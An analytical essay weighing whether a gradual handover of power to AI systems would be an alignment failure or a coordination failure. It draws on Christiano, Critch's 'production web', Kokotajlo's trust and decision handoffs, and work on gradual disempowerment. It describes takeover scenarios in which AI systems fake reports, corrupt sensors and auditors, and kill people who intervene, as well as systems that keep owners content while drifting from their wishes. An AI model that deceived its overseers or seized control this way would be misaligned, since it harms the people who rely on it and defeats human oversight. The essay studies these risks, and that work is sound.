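# Handing power to AI: alignment failure or coordination failure?

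## What it means to hand power to AI, and two explanations of how it could go wrong

People hand power to AI when they give AI systems the authority to decide or act on their behalf. Most such arrangements are small and easy to end. But researchers who study catastrophic risk worry that, over some years, companies, governments and armies might pass so many decisions to AI systems that the systems end up with decisive power. People might do this knowingly. Some of these researchers attribute the danger to a coordination failure, in which rivals delegate faster than any of them would like, and others to an alignment failure, in which the AI systems have the wrong aims.

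For example, the board of a kitchen appliance firm might let an AI system run purchasing. The system compares suppliers and places orders up to a spending limit, and a manager signs off on each order. Costs fall, so after a year the board raises the limit and the manager checks only the largest orders. The directors then ask the system for advice on strategy, since it already has more information about prices and suppliers than anyone at the firm. Soon it is choosing which factories to expand and which products to drop, and the directors review its proposals once a month. When a rival firm abolishes its own monthly meeting and starts closing deals in hours, the directors cut their reviews to once a quarter, then to once a year, and eventually stop reading the proposals.

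The board delegated authority over purchasing to the AI system. The board is the principal, the body that hands over a task, and the system is its delegate. The manager's signature and the monthly meeting are human checks, the points at which people review, correct or stop what a delegate does. The rival's quicker deals put the board under competitive pressure, because the directors now expect to lose business if they delegate less than other firms do. One appliance maker in this position would matter little, but if most large companies, banks, ministries and armies were in it too, AI systems would hold decisive power because people had given it to them. This outcome is called takeover by delegation.

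*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes much the same sequence for a whole economy. AI systems start with emails and administrative chores, go on to run projects and departments, and finally manage supply chains too large for any person to follow. Each step saves time or money, and none looks like giving up control. But the handover could be hard to reverse. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety, the researcher Paul Christiano imagined people delegating their work to something like 100 billion AI "employees". By then, he said, people would have no other way to get the work done, and the combined system would be powerful enough to stop them from undoing the change.

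### Why nobody has to be deceived

Nobody lied to the directors of the appliance firm, whereas many stories about AI catastrophe involve a system that hides its aims until it can strike. The *International AI Safety Report*, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats the two kinds of case separately, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) sets out its distinction. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that get around human oversight or oppose it. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions because of competitive pressure or strong trust in the systems, and the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) defines the passive case more plainly as people no longer exercising meaningful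 oversight, for a variety of reasons. These definitions show that the passive case is coherent, but not how likely it is.

People can give up oversight for ordinary reasons. Those who work with a reliable subordinate develop what *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls a zone of indifference, a range of decisions they accept without checking further. Those who still check may rely on the wrong evidence. According to studies collected in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), users take fluent prose or citations as a sign of accuracy, and experienced programmers who supervise coding agents treat an agent's stated plan as a good guide to what it will do.

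The directors hand decisions over knowingly, but they may well not know how little their remaining checks are worth. A check can stay on the organisation chart long after it has stopped working. The starkest example in *Signals in the Noise* (2026) comes from war. Officers remained in the loop, but they approved the outputs of AI-assisted targeting systems in as little as twenty seconds, mostly to confirm one demographic characteristic, without examining how the system had classified the target.

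### Alignment and coordination

Christiano also gave the definition of alignment that much of this debate uses. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), he wrote that an AI system is aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants it to do.

Suppose a family hires an estate agent to sell its house for the best price. The agent would earn almost the same commission on a slightly lower price and wants to finish this week, so he talks the family into the first offer. He is badly aligned with them. Another agent works hard for the family but gets the same poor price because she misjudges the market. She is well aligned but not very good at her job. Christiano likewise defines alignment by an assistant's motives, so extra knowledge or skill makes the assistant better but not more aligned. An assistant who buys you apples in the sincere belief that you like them is aligned with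 you even if you prefer oranges. An aligned system could still misread an instruction, miss a harmful side effect, or even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one.

Christiano rightly calls this definition extremely imprecise. It is unclear what counts as "trying" in a machine, and developers can't simply infer a system's aims from the objective they trained it on. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, for example, but hardly anyone tries to maximise that. "What the person wants" is even harder to define. But the definition's narrowness is useful here. Some writers use "alignment" to mean more or less whatever it takes to make AI turn out well, which makes every AI disaster an alignment failure by definition, so none could be a coordination failure instead. In the narrow sense, alignment is a matter of degree, and a perfectly aligned delegate is an idealisation.

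Alignment in this sense is also a relation between one delegate and one principal. Suppose a divorcing couple each hire a lawyer. Each lawyer does exactly what the client asks, and two years of legal fees use up the value of the house the couple were fighting over. Both lawyers had one-to-one alignment with their clients (some writers say "single-single alignment"), but that didn't determine how the lawyers would treat each other.

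A coordination failure happens when every party would change course if the others did too, but none can safely do so alone. Overfishing is the textbook example. Ten crews share a bay. If each lands 100 tonnes a year, the stock renews itself. A crew that lands 150 earns 50% more this year, while the damage from its extra 50 tonnes is spread across all ten. Every crew has the same incentive, so they all land 150 and the stock collapses, even though nobody has misunderstood anything or disobeyed an order. Every skipper would have accepted a limit of 100 that bound everybody, but a skipper who goes back to 100 alone loses a third of his income and saves very few fish.

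The boards of the appliance firms could be in the same position as the skippers. Each would gladly keep its monthly review if its rivals kept theirs, but expects to lose the business if it is the only one that does.

### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

"Handing power to AI" can mean two things. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research organisation, distinguished them in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a rough draft he posted for comment in March 2026. A trust handoff puts AI systems in a position where they could betray people, who then depend on them not to. A decision handoff lets AI systems make the decisions in practice, even if a human still formally approves them.

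Both kinds of handoff can be small or large. Kokotajlo's example of a small trust handoff is letting Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write most of his codebase, even though it could have planted security holes he would never notice. His small decision handoff is accepting whatever file structure the agent suggests, unless it is obviously absurd, instead of choosing one himself. His large examples come from *AI 2027*, his organisation's fictional scenario. In it, thousands of copies of an AI system help to secure the network they run on, and the developer then asks the system to design its own successor. If the system is disloyal, the developer has already lost. In another branch, an obedient system negotiates a treaty with its Chinese counterpart, and the committee in charge raises no objection. Every time the committee objected in the past, the system patiently explained why it was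 wrong and persuaded its members.

Kokotajlo illustrates how to tell whether a decision handoff has happened by imagining a child king who trusts his Grand Vizier. The king's word is still law, but an outsider trying to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour or reform its taxes would do better to study the vizier than the king.

A trust handoff and a decision handoff can each happen without the other. If the appliance firm's AI system maintains the servers, writes the payment software and holds the passwords, it could empty the accounts overnight, even if the directors still decide on every purchase and factory themselves. If the system instead has no passwords, staff place each order by hand, and auditors and other AI systems watch for sabotage, it can do the firm little harm by treachery. But it is still running the firm if the directors adopt every plan it writes. Kokotajlo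 finds this second arrangement hard to imagine across a whole society, because the safeguards would have to be good enough to defeat a determined takeover attempt. He expects a decision handoff usually to come some time after a trust handoff.

He gives another example that bears on alignment. A nonprofit's board is choosing a chief executive, and one candidate is completely honest and would step down the moment the board asked, but has a different philosophy and a larger appetite for risk. The board could safely trust this person and still be right not to hire them. Similarly, an AI system might never lie or disobey, yet lead to outcomes people did not want if they let it decide everything.

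One reader of the draft called both terms slippery. A company's employees could wreck it if they all decided to, and the working class could expropriate the shareholders if it ever acted together, but nobody says that shareholders have "handed off trust". This reader preferred to ask how much oversight there is, how well the checks and balances are designed, and whether there is one AI system or many competing ones. Kokotajlo liked the comparison and said he was dissatisfied with his own wording. The objection weakens the idea that a handoff happens on a particular date, but it does less damage to the distinction between the two handoffs, since Kokotajlo had already said that both are matters of degree. Another reader proposed an intermediate case, a president who personally makes every decision on the basis of briefings written by an AI system.

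It also matters who hands over power and whether they can take it back. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, a separate essay that borrows Kokotajlo's two terms, considers handovers by a single AI company, by governments, by coalitions and by humanity as a whole. It says the AI systems might return decisions to people, for instance if they concluded that the handover had been a mistake, and so recommends keeping human institutions in place in the meantime. A commenter thought this too weak, arguing that people learn to judge hard decisions by making them, so an institution that only reviews an AI system's proposals can go on sounding competent long after it has lost the ability to do the work.

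### Where the power ends up

Suppose the appliance firm's directors have stopped reading the file, and so has every other board. Three quite different situations could lie behind that.

The AI systems may hold the power, which is takeover by delegation in the strict sense. People still vote and sign documents, but the systems' aims determine what happens.

A few people may instead hold power through the AI systems. The appliance firm and all its rivals probably rent their AI from the same one or two suppliers, whose owners may ultimately control the systems. An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, described people handing their decisions to tools owned by the top two AI companies, and those companies' owners gaining influence. This is usually called power concentration, and it is not always easy to distinguish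 from rule by AI. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that if one to five companies each run a million copies of their one to three smartest systems, then roughly ten minds get to decide almost everything. He said nobody currently chooses those minds' values, because nobody has worked out how to specify them. The owners might therefore wrongly believe they were ruling through AI.

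People may also keep power and use it badly. The directors might take back every decision and poison the river the town drinks from, with a loyal system carrying out their orders. Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI risk, raised a larger version in the comments under Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), in which groups of people settle the universe with the help of their AI systems and each builds its own version of utopia, some of them terrible. Christiano replied that he would class this as a different problem from alignment, although aligned systems might help people deal with it.

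Preventing one of these outcomes can lead to another. AI systems that obey their owners perfectly would prevent rule by AI, but if they had only two owners, everyone else would still lose control.

### Removing one failure at a time

The two explanations lead to different predictions about what would happen if one failure were removed, which gives us a way to test them. Suppose the appliance firms keep racing, but every AI system is perfectly aligned with its own board. If the boards still lose control, competition is enough by itself to cause the loss. Now suppose the firms have an enforceable agreement to keep the monthly review, but the systems are as imperfectly aligned as before. If the boards still lose control, misalignment is enough by itself. If they keep control in both cases, the loss requires both failures together. If they lose control in both cases, either failure may be enough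 without the other, or there may be a third cause, such as indifference. Some people would question the word "loss", since handing over control might sometimes be the right choice.

The test doesn't fully separate the two failures, because fixing one might also fix the other. Perfectly aligned systems might negotiate the agreement that their principals could not. Better coordination could also improve alignment, because a firm in a hurry spends less on making its systems loyal. An answer is therefore useful only if it explains what the boards and their systems would do once one failure was fixed.

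The dispute goes back to *What failure looks like*, in which Christiano described people slowly losing control of society to systems that pursue easily measured goals. He presented this as what happens if developers fail to solve alignment. Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, argued in posts up to 2021 that competition could push people out even if each company's AI served its board well. In 2025, a paper on gradual disempowerment (a slow loss of human influence as AI replaces human work) extended the worry from companies to the economy, culture and the state. But competition was already part of Christiano's story, in which a state that slows down soon falls behind the others economically and militarily.

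## The case that it is a coordination failure

Critch's argument in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) starts from the race between rivals in a "multipolar" world, where many companies or states have powerful AI. The post's main story is about a "production web", a network of automated companies that trade mostly with each other and eventually no longer need people.

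### The production web

The story begins with software that reads a company's accounts, messages and workflows and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can also direct their staff and settle quarrels. It soon replaces managers at many levels, including some chief executives, and companies that keep human managers start to fall behind.

Critch described the boardroom scenes in more detail when readers questioned him. At first the directors meet the automated chief executive regularly, and their comments keep its decisions close to what they want. Then they notice that the meetings slow the company down, so they increasingly tell the system to act without them, even if it warns them that its decisions will match their wishes less well. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to strike a bargain. Critch pointed to antitrust law as one obstacle,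 presumably because rivals who agree to slow down together can look like a cartel.

Suppose two appliance firms each make £100 million a year, and each board would pay £10 million to keep its monthly review. A firm that drops its review while its rival keeps one takes £20 million of business from the rival. If both keep the review, each board values its position at £110 million. If only one drops it, that board gets £120 million, and the other is left with £80 million and a review, worth £90 million to it. The other board can get back to £100 million by dropping its review too. Each board therefore does better without the review whatever the other does, so both drop it and end up with £100 million, which they consider £10 million worse than where they started.

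In this account, the automated chief executive follows its instructions. The board told it to go faster, which meant making more of the trade-offs that the directors would rather have avoided.

The companies then begin to prefer dealing with one another. In *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale harms from AI, Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell described pressure on a firm both to automate its own work and to deal with partners who have automated theirs, because those partners close deals faster. The second pressure makes it harder for a firm to refuse to automate. An appliance firm with good products and fair prices could still lose its suppliers if they won't wait for its directors to meet. Critch and Russell put cases like this under "diffusion of responsibility", where many people build the technology and no one is uniquely accountable for it.

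In the 2021 story, the automated companies expand into materials, construction, utilities and robot manufacturing until they can supply each other with everything they need. Human workers leave with generous retirement packages, and goods become very cheap. The companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Suing the companies is hard because American antitrust cases mostly depend on whether consumers are worse off, and consumers are doing well. The directors can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies keep using up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen, until people can't survive.

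### A pattern that doesn't depend on who takes part

Critch told the story several times, changing the roles but keeping the same ending. In one version, the software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, the banks automate instead of losing their customers, and regulators demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and the stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. In a fast version, automated organisations are doing business with almost every major company within 150 days.

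He called such a pattern a robust agent-agnostic process. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. It is agent-agnostic because it doesn't much matter who walks in front. It may be easier to keep one friend away from the restaurant by changing the whole group's mind than by persuading that friend alone.

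Competition keeps the production web going in a similar way. Critch compared it to a control loop, like the one a thermostat uses to hold a room at a set temperature. Whenever a company slows down to let people check its decisions, it loses business to companies that don't, and the economy returns to its course. If one appliance firm brings back its monthly review, or a court shuts the firm down, its rivals take over its orders. Critch concluded that aligning or shutting down particular AI systems or companies would not be enough, and might even be harder than changing the structure they work in.

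He made the same point about war. Two countries each build an AI system that watches for an attack by the other. In the first version, the systems retaliate automatically. In the second, people read the systems' output and decide how to respond, but they have public instructions to retaliate with everything they have. A malfunction sets off a catastrophic war in both versions. The human check makes no difference because the people are told to respond as the machines would and rely on the machines for their information.

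Critch saw this view as compatible with thinking about individual AI systems, and said the two were no more contradictory than chemistry and biology. He said it was valuable, and arguably necessary, both to give AI systems strong preferences against pushing people aside and to reduce competitive pressure. The strongest form of the view is therefore that better AI systems alone can't solve the problem.

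One reader who considered Critch's post among the most important ever written on AI risk still objected that its stories assume a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can object to what a company does. This matters for the robustness claim in particular, because if the control loop takes fifty years to punish a slow firm, boards and governments have that long to agree on something.

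### Why almost aligned may not be enough

In the production web story, Critch wrote that the companies' true objectives were large, opaque networks of parameters that developers had tuned to produce good business results. Christiano and others replied that such companies are simply misaligned, which would make the story an alignment failure rather than a coordination failure. Critch was willing to call them imperfectly aligned, but he objected to treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. He expected researchers to find ways of increasing alignment but never to guarantee it, so boards would always be working with systems that did nearly what they wanted.

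He thought it unsafe to round "nearly" up, and gave some arithmetic to show why. However many times you multiply 1 by itself, you get 1. With 0.9999 the result after a million multiplications is

0.9999^1,000,000 ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴

or about 4 in 10⁴⁴. The decline is hard to see at first. After 100 multiplications 99% is left, after 10,000 about 37%, and after 100,000 less than 0.005%.

Critch offered this as a warning about rounding and didn't say what the million steps would be. One natural reading is a long chain of delegation, in which each AI system hands work to the next and each handover preserves 99.99% of what the principal wanted. The calculation then holds only if every error pushes the same way and nobody repairs any of them. A million random errors of 0.0001 in either direction would mostly cancel, typically adding up to about 0.1, which is noticeable but leaves most of the original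 aim. If someone checks every hundred steps and restores what was lost, the loss never exceeds about 1%.

The production web gives some reason to expect the bad case. Competition favours errors that raise output over errors that lower it, so the errors would tend to point in one direction, and the boards have waived the reviews that would have caught them. A third possibility is that a sufficiently aligned system would want to find and correct its own faults, and so move closer to perfect alignment over time. Critch doubted that many systems would start close enough for this to work. That is a judgement about how AI systems will behave, which the arithmetic can't settle.

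He also had to explain why the automated chief executives, which are good negotiators, don't negotiate a way out. He answered that some agreements are much easier to reach than others. Two companies can readily agree on a price for steel, but it is far harder for them to specify how much human oversight each should keep, or to check that the other is keeping it. So the systems would make many agreements about production and few about protecting what people value. Critch drew on Wei Dai, who had suggested that groups with uniform values might outcompete groups with mixed ones because they coordinate better, and that AI might strengthen the effect. This is one of the less developed parts of the case. When Christiano asked for concrete examples, Critch mentioned two monopolies that agree to charge each other less, which companies already do without endangering anybody.

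### Critch's odds

In the same discussion Critch described how the race could play out between whole cultures. Two cultures have advanced AI, and both want to preserve human values. A group that puts efficiency ahead of those values forms in the first culture, so gradually that the two cultures' leaders never meet to stop it. The group's automated companies make the first culture richer and, in time, strong enough to threaten the second. By then the first culture's leaders can't restrain the group, and the second culture lets a similar group grow to keep up. Throughout, the AI systems do what the members of these groups want. The extra productivity in any one year is too small to alarm a regulator, but a group that grows two percentage points faster than everyone else doubles its relative size in about 35 years.

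Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would race to the bottom this century, each gradually giving up control over its technology until humanity unintentionally went extinct. He put the chance of a world takeover by a single power at no more than about 3%. He said both estimates had fallen over the previous three years because AI researchers had become more willing to discuss the dangers and governments had begun pushing to regulate the industry.

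These are one researcher's betting odds, and they don't cleanly separate alignment failure from coordination failure. The 10% covers cultures racing each other to extinction with either well-aligned or badly aligned AI.

By 2024 Critch was far more pessimistic. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* he gave a 35% chance that people would go extinct because they lost control of one of the first AI systems with general human-level abilities. He gave a further 50% chance that they would go extinct after gradually ceding control of the Earth to such systems, for a total of 85%. His account of the cause had also changed. He now expected between 1% and 10% of people to knowingly tolerate the replacement of humanity because they were selfish, cared only about the near future or saw AI as humanity's children. He expected these people to gain power as the economy shifted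 towards machines. He based the range partly on conversations with hundreds of colleagues in AI. He argued that obedient AI would not help because it would obey these people too.

This fits a coordination failure less well than the 2021 story does, because all the boards in the production web would have preferred a different outcome, while the people Critch described in 2024 would not mind the one they got. Everyone else would still have to act together to restrain them. One reader of the 2024 post thought they probably could, since people who would strongly oppose extinction hold most economic and political power. The reader thought it would be harder for them to agree that extinction was coming and what to do about it.

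### When societies stop needing people

The production web is mainly about companies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader mechanism that also affects people who have no role in running them.

The argument starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well. This is partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But companies have also needed workers, ideas have needed people to believe and repeat them, and governments have needed taxpayers and soldiers, so none of them could neglect people completely for long. This second influence is easy to overlook because it has always been there. If AI systems do the work, it disappears, and so does much of the deliberate influence, since a strike, for example, achieves little against a company that doesn't need the strikers.

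In the economy, people would lose power by losing their wages. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply your coffee because they want to be paid, and you can buy it because somebody pays for your work. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. If AI replaces most workers, they lose their wages and companies have less reason to make what they want. People might still live well for a time on investments or state payments while making fewer and fewer of the decisions. In a worse case, AI operations outbid them for land and energy, and food becomes expensive even as entertainment becomes almost free. The warning could come late. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages first rise, then collapse before automation is complete.

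Competition pushes companies along this path, as it does in the production web, but they also have other incentives. Employers pay taxes on human workers and must follow labour laws that have few equivalents for AI. People also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which leaves employers with fewer people to hire and more reason to use AI. The shift could begin well before AI systems work on their own. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, argues that workers will probably first have to compete with teams of people and AI. If those teams win on efficiency but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people value while people are still doing part of it.

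Harmful ideologies have spread throughout history, but culture has had its own safeguard, because an ideology that ruined its community usually declined with it. AI systems can write, pass on and respond to cultural material themselves, so a harmful idea might no longer need a healthy human community to survive. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and those texts became training data for later models. Other companies' models then took on a similar character after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the character had spread partly because models could easily reproduce it.

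People would accept much of this willingly. AI companions can offer patience and affection that many people struggle to find elsewhere, and staying out gets harder as more conversation and entertainment pass through AI. The growing difficulty of staying out resembles the pressure on the boards. But a treaty between rivals wouldn't remove the appeal of AI companions, because they give people something they want.

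States have depended on people for money, soldiers and officials. Governments that needed educated workers and willing recruits had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Citizens tend to have less influence over governments funded by oil revenue instead of taxes, and Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar if governments come to be funded by taxes on AI companies. Even dictators have to consider that soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but automated security forces might not refuse. Governments would still have strong reasons to automate, because a country that relied on people for its defence and administration could fall behind its rivals.

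Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the three would keep each other in check, with the state regulating companies and public opinion restraining the state. Their influence on each other can work against people as well as for them. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both laws and public attitudes. Fixing one problem can also create another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the state pays everyone an income. That prevents poverty, but citizens now depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. If the state also polices AI-made culture to protect them, it gains power over what they read and hear. And since companies, governments and individuals all have reasons to hand more work to AI at the same time, none of the three is likely to stay strong enough to rescue the others.

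*Memetic Capture* (2026), a paper on AI and culture, argues that the cycle starts with culture. People form their values through culture, so a distorted culture distorts politics, which weakens regulation of the economy and leads to more AI and further distortion. As evidence that this has begun, the paper claims that social media algorithms have shifted election results, but it cites only a 2014 text, which is weak support for such a large claim.

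### What alignment would leave unsolved

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that methods of aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions are "not sufficient". They say that societies could drift away from human interests even if each AI system successfully followed its instructions. For example, a finance ministry's system could collect the right taxes from AI companies, a police force's system could prevent riots as ordered, and a company's system could make its owners richer. A citizen who had lost her job, paid no tax and couldn't protest would still have much less influence than before, and none of these systems would be acting on her behalf.

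The argument is strong for that citizen but weaker for the minister. A system can follow its instructions exactly and still fail to do what its principal wants, and an adviser aligned in Christiano's sense would presumably warn the minister if he was about to lose control. So the examples show that one-to-one alignment could leave most people powerless, but not that everyone would lose power to the AI systems.

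Not all of this is a coordination failure. If AI did all the work of a single world government with no rivals, that government would also stop needing its citizens, and it might well stop listening to them. Competition still matters because it makes the change faster and harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues expect that those who resist competitive pressure will lose their place to those who don't. Their mechanism also requires AI to keep improving until it can replace people nearly everywhere. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as one of their shared assumptions. If progress stalled and some essential work still required people, those people would keep some of their leverage.

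### Competitive pressure and the wish to stay in charge

The two appliance firms gave up their reviews because each board stood to gain or lose £20 million and valued the review at only £10 million. If the directors had valued it at £30 million, each firm would have done better to keep it whatever the other did, and the race would never have started. Defenders of the coordination view therefore have to show that competitive pressure outweighs leaders' wish to stay in charge. They have to show this for governments as well as boards, since a government that wanted to could make the monthly review compulsory for every firm in the country.

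The best argument that handing power to AI is a coordination failure is that nobody has to choose between the company and control of it. The directors choose between holding one meeting and winning one contract, and the meeting usually seems worth less. They can make that choice a hundred times without ever deciding to give up control. But then their mistake is partly that they don't see where the small steps lead, and better information might correct it without any agreement between rivals.

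Critch's stories and the historical parallels in *Gradual Disempowerment* make it believable that rivals could push each other into giving up human checks one at a time, but they don't measure how large the competitive advantage would be. It is harder to believe that a head of government who foresaw the outcome would let the process continue in order to keep up, and the case depends on that happening in several countries at once.

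## The case that it is an alignment failure

Several researchers thought Critch's post on the production web described an alignment failure. They agreed that competition would push companies to hand over decisions quickly. But in their view, a board could hand over every decision to an AI and lose nothing, as long as the AI was really trying to do what the board wanted. If they are right, the race between the appliance firms is dangerous only because the firms are adopting systems that aren't trying to do what their boards want.

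### What happens to the proceeds

Christiano asked why the companies in Critch's story stop benefiting their own shareholders. A company run by aligned AI would also replace its staff, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could. Competition explains this behavior, but not why the owners stop benefiting.

Suppose the appliance firm's directors hold no meetings for ten years, and the AI system makes the firm twenty times richer. The directors then ask it to spend half the money on farmland and clean water for their town. An aligned system does so, because it moved fast only to give them more to spend. In the production web, the companies keep building factories while people run short of food and eventually oxygen. Christiano pointed out that the companies still manage to get electricity and new factories, so systems that cared about their owners would presumably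 put the same effort into supplying oxygen for them.

Critch answered that the systems were aligned enough to keep each board content with the systems' decisions, given the competition. Christiano thought that keeping someone content while drifting away from what they want was "a paradigm example of being misaligned". He compared it to taking someone's belongings and returning them only if the owner checks every day. He said it was also what you would get if you made no progress on alignment and put existing machine learning systems in charge.

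This criticism works better against the end of Critch's story than the beginning. Early on, the automated chief executive may warn the directors about skipping meetings, as an honest employee would. But an honest employee who later noticed the company using up the town's drinking water would message the directors, even if nobody had scheduled a meeting. If the systems notice and keep quiet, they are misaligned in Christiano's sense. If they speak up and the directors can't act because of their rivals, the problem is a coordination failure. The systems might also never notice, though that is hard to believe if they outperform people at running everything else.

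Critch thought people were already on a slippery slope, since many workers feel used by their employers. Christiano replied that this shows the economy serving some people better than others, not companies failing their shareholders. Another reader made a better case that companies drift from human interests, arguing that they aim for a high share price, which isn't the same as what is good for shareholders, who may also be harmed by a company's pollution.

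One commenter suggested that the real disagreement between Christiano and Critch was about how hard the skipped check-ins were. If a small team could correct the system in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned, and the main problem is the pressure to skip the check-in. If the correction took a large part of the effort that went into training the system, Christiano's description fits better. The commenter guessed that Christiano expected check-ins to get much harder as AI improved, while Critch expected them to stay fairly easy but become too slow for a competitive firm.

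### Keeping watch and still losing

Critch's post prompted Christiano to publish *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), which he had written a few months earlier. In this story, people do keep checking. The failure is "outer" because it lies in the target that developers set in training. The AI systems learn that target, which is to make things look good to people, including people who investigate later, but that differs from what people want.

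The story begins with an economic boom. AI systems run factories, warehouses and construction sites, advise investors and help the American military choose its drones. People soon can't tell why one factory design is better than another, so they judge the systems by results, such as whether shareholders get paid and whether American cities survive in war games.

Some results turn out to be fake. An investment adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the drones can corrupt its communications to make everything look fine.

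People fix each of these problems. They penalise a system heavily if anyone later discovers fraud, and they add satellites, cameras, and auditors who check other auditors. When drones start to steal and kidnap, governments set up surveillance and record-keeping so that somebody is liable for every attack. States sign treaties against the worst abuses. As far as anyone can measure, these fixes work, and people are healthier and happier.

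But each fix trains the systems to avoid reports of trouble. As long as people understand the machinery, that is nearly the same as avoiding trouble. Later, machines build the sensors, run the networks that carry the data and investigate the alarms. People have trained some watchdog systems to look for frightening things, so those systems always find something, and people grow numb to the warnings. Finally the machines disable or seize the sensors, replace the data with images of good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

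The people in this story cooperate much better than Critch's boards do. They regulate companies and sign treaties, but they still lose because they can't tell whether the systems that enforce the rules are honest. Christiano later said that every machine in the story was misaligned. None was trying to help people but failing because of how the others behaved. An aligned watchdog would have explained to people how the sensors might be corrupted and advised them on how to prevent it.

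Competition still plays a large part in the story. For a long time people could shut the new factories down, but no country could do so alone without becoming militarily irrelevant. Christiano acknowledged that people might have escaped by foreseeing the outcome and making deals to avoid it. The story therefore gives reason to think that treaties between countries that keep racing won't be enough, but it doesn't show that an agreement to stop would fail.

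In Christiano's story, alignment is harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected, and he put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. The main events take about three years, which he considered a bit fast, and he thought people would probably have more time to solve the problem. One reader asked why no security system would earn a reward by exposing the plot. Christiano replied that the machines' plans would have to be too complicated for people to recognise as bad even after someone had pointed out all the catches. He called this one of the big ways the story was gloomier than he usually expected.

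In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano explained how the world could become so hard to follow. AI systems will be fast and numerous, and they will have seen far more data about their fields than any person has. People who deploy an AI system now often have to understand it quite well, but AI may take over that work too.

### What it costs to keep human values

Critch feared that organisations that only want more resources would outgrow those that also spend money on people. Christiano thought this would happen far too slowly to matter. He estimated that if he saved 95% of his income while the average person saved 99%, his share of the world would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

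The loss is actually smaller if wealth grows in proportion to the share of income saved. Once average wealth has multiplied by G, the lower saver keeps this fraction of his original share:

G^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ G^(−0.04)

With G at 10,000 this comes to about 69%. The lower saver's share halves only when wealth has grown by a factor of 2^(0.99/0.04), or about 28 million. Christiano's figure is closer to correct if people instead reinvest 95% or 99% of everything they own each time the economy doubles, which leaves the lower saver with about 58%.

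He also thought the cost of keeping people safe and comfortable was low. If it takes 5% of a community's income today, it will take 0.0005% after 10,000-fold growth. This assumes that food and land don't get more expensive, but Kulveit and colleagues fear they will.

The model leaves out falling returns. The economist Philip Trammell notes that a third hammer is less useful than the first two to someone with two hands, and that extra saving slightly lowers what everybody's capital earns. This slows the whole economy, but if everyone earns the same return, the lower saver still has 69% of his old share when average wealth has grown 10,000-fold.

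It matters much more if returns differ. Suppose the appliance firm that keeps its monthly review reinvests as much as its rivals but grows only four-fifths as fast because it decides more slowly. By the time its rivals are 10,000 times richer, it has about 16% of its original share. So Christiano's calculation shows that a firm can spend money on people at little cost, but not that it loses little by waiting for people to make decisions. A board with an aligned delegate wouldn't have to wait, because it could let the system run at full speed and decide later how to use the money.

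The model also assumes that people get to keep what they own. Christiano himself thought that war typically moves far more wealth than differences in saving do. He said competition was most likely to do harm through war between groups that save different amounts, or through a race into space with insecure property rights. He thought the sensible response was to work out which treaties people, or aligned machines acting for them, would try to make.

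Critch agreed that supporting people would be a very small burden in the long run, but he thought that in the early years, groups that only cared about power could quickly get ahead, partly because groups with one simple aim find it easier to cooperate. Christiano tested this explanation with the example of widget makers in the United States and China. If they shared their methods freely, the widget industry would grow faster than other industries. But an American firm that gave its methods away would do worse than one that sold them, so competition would eliminate the firms that shared. This is a good objection to Critch's explanation because the production web consists of companies that compete for profit. It doesn't rule out some other early advantage.

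### A few governments with honest advisers

No board in Critch's story can afford to stop alone. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about the economics of advanced AI, argued that governments could make them all stop. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, in a world economy of more than $130 trillion. The world figure seems to adjust for local prices while the others don't, which would understate these countries' share. The AI and computing industries were even more concentrated in these countries. Shulman noted that these powers already regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction.

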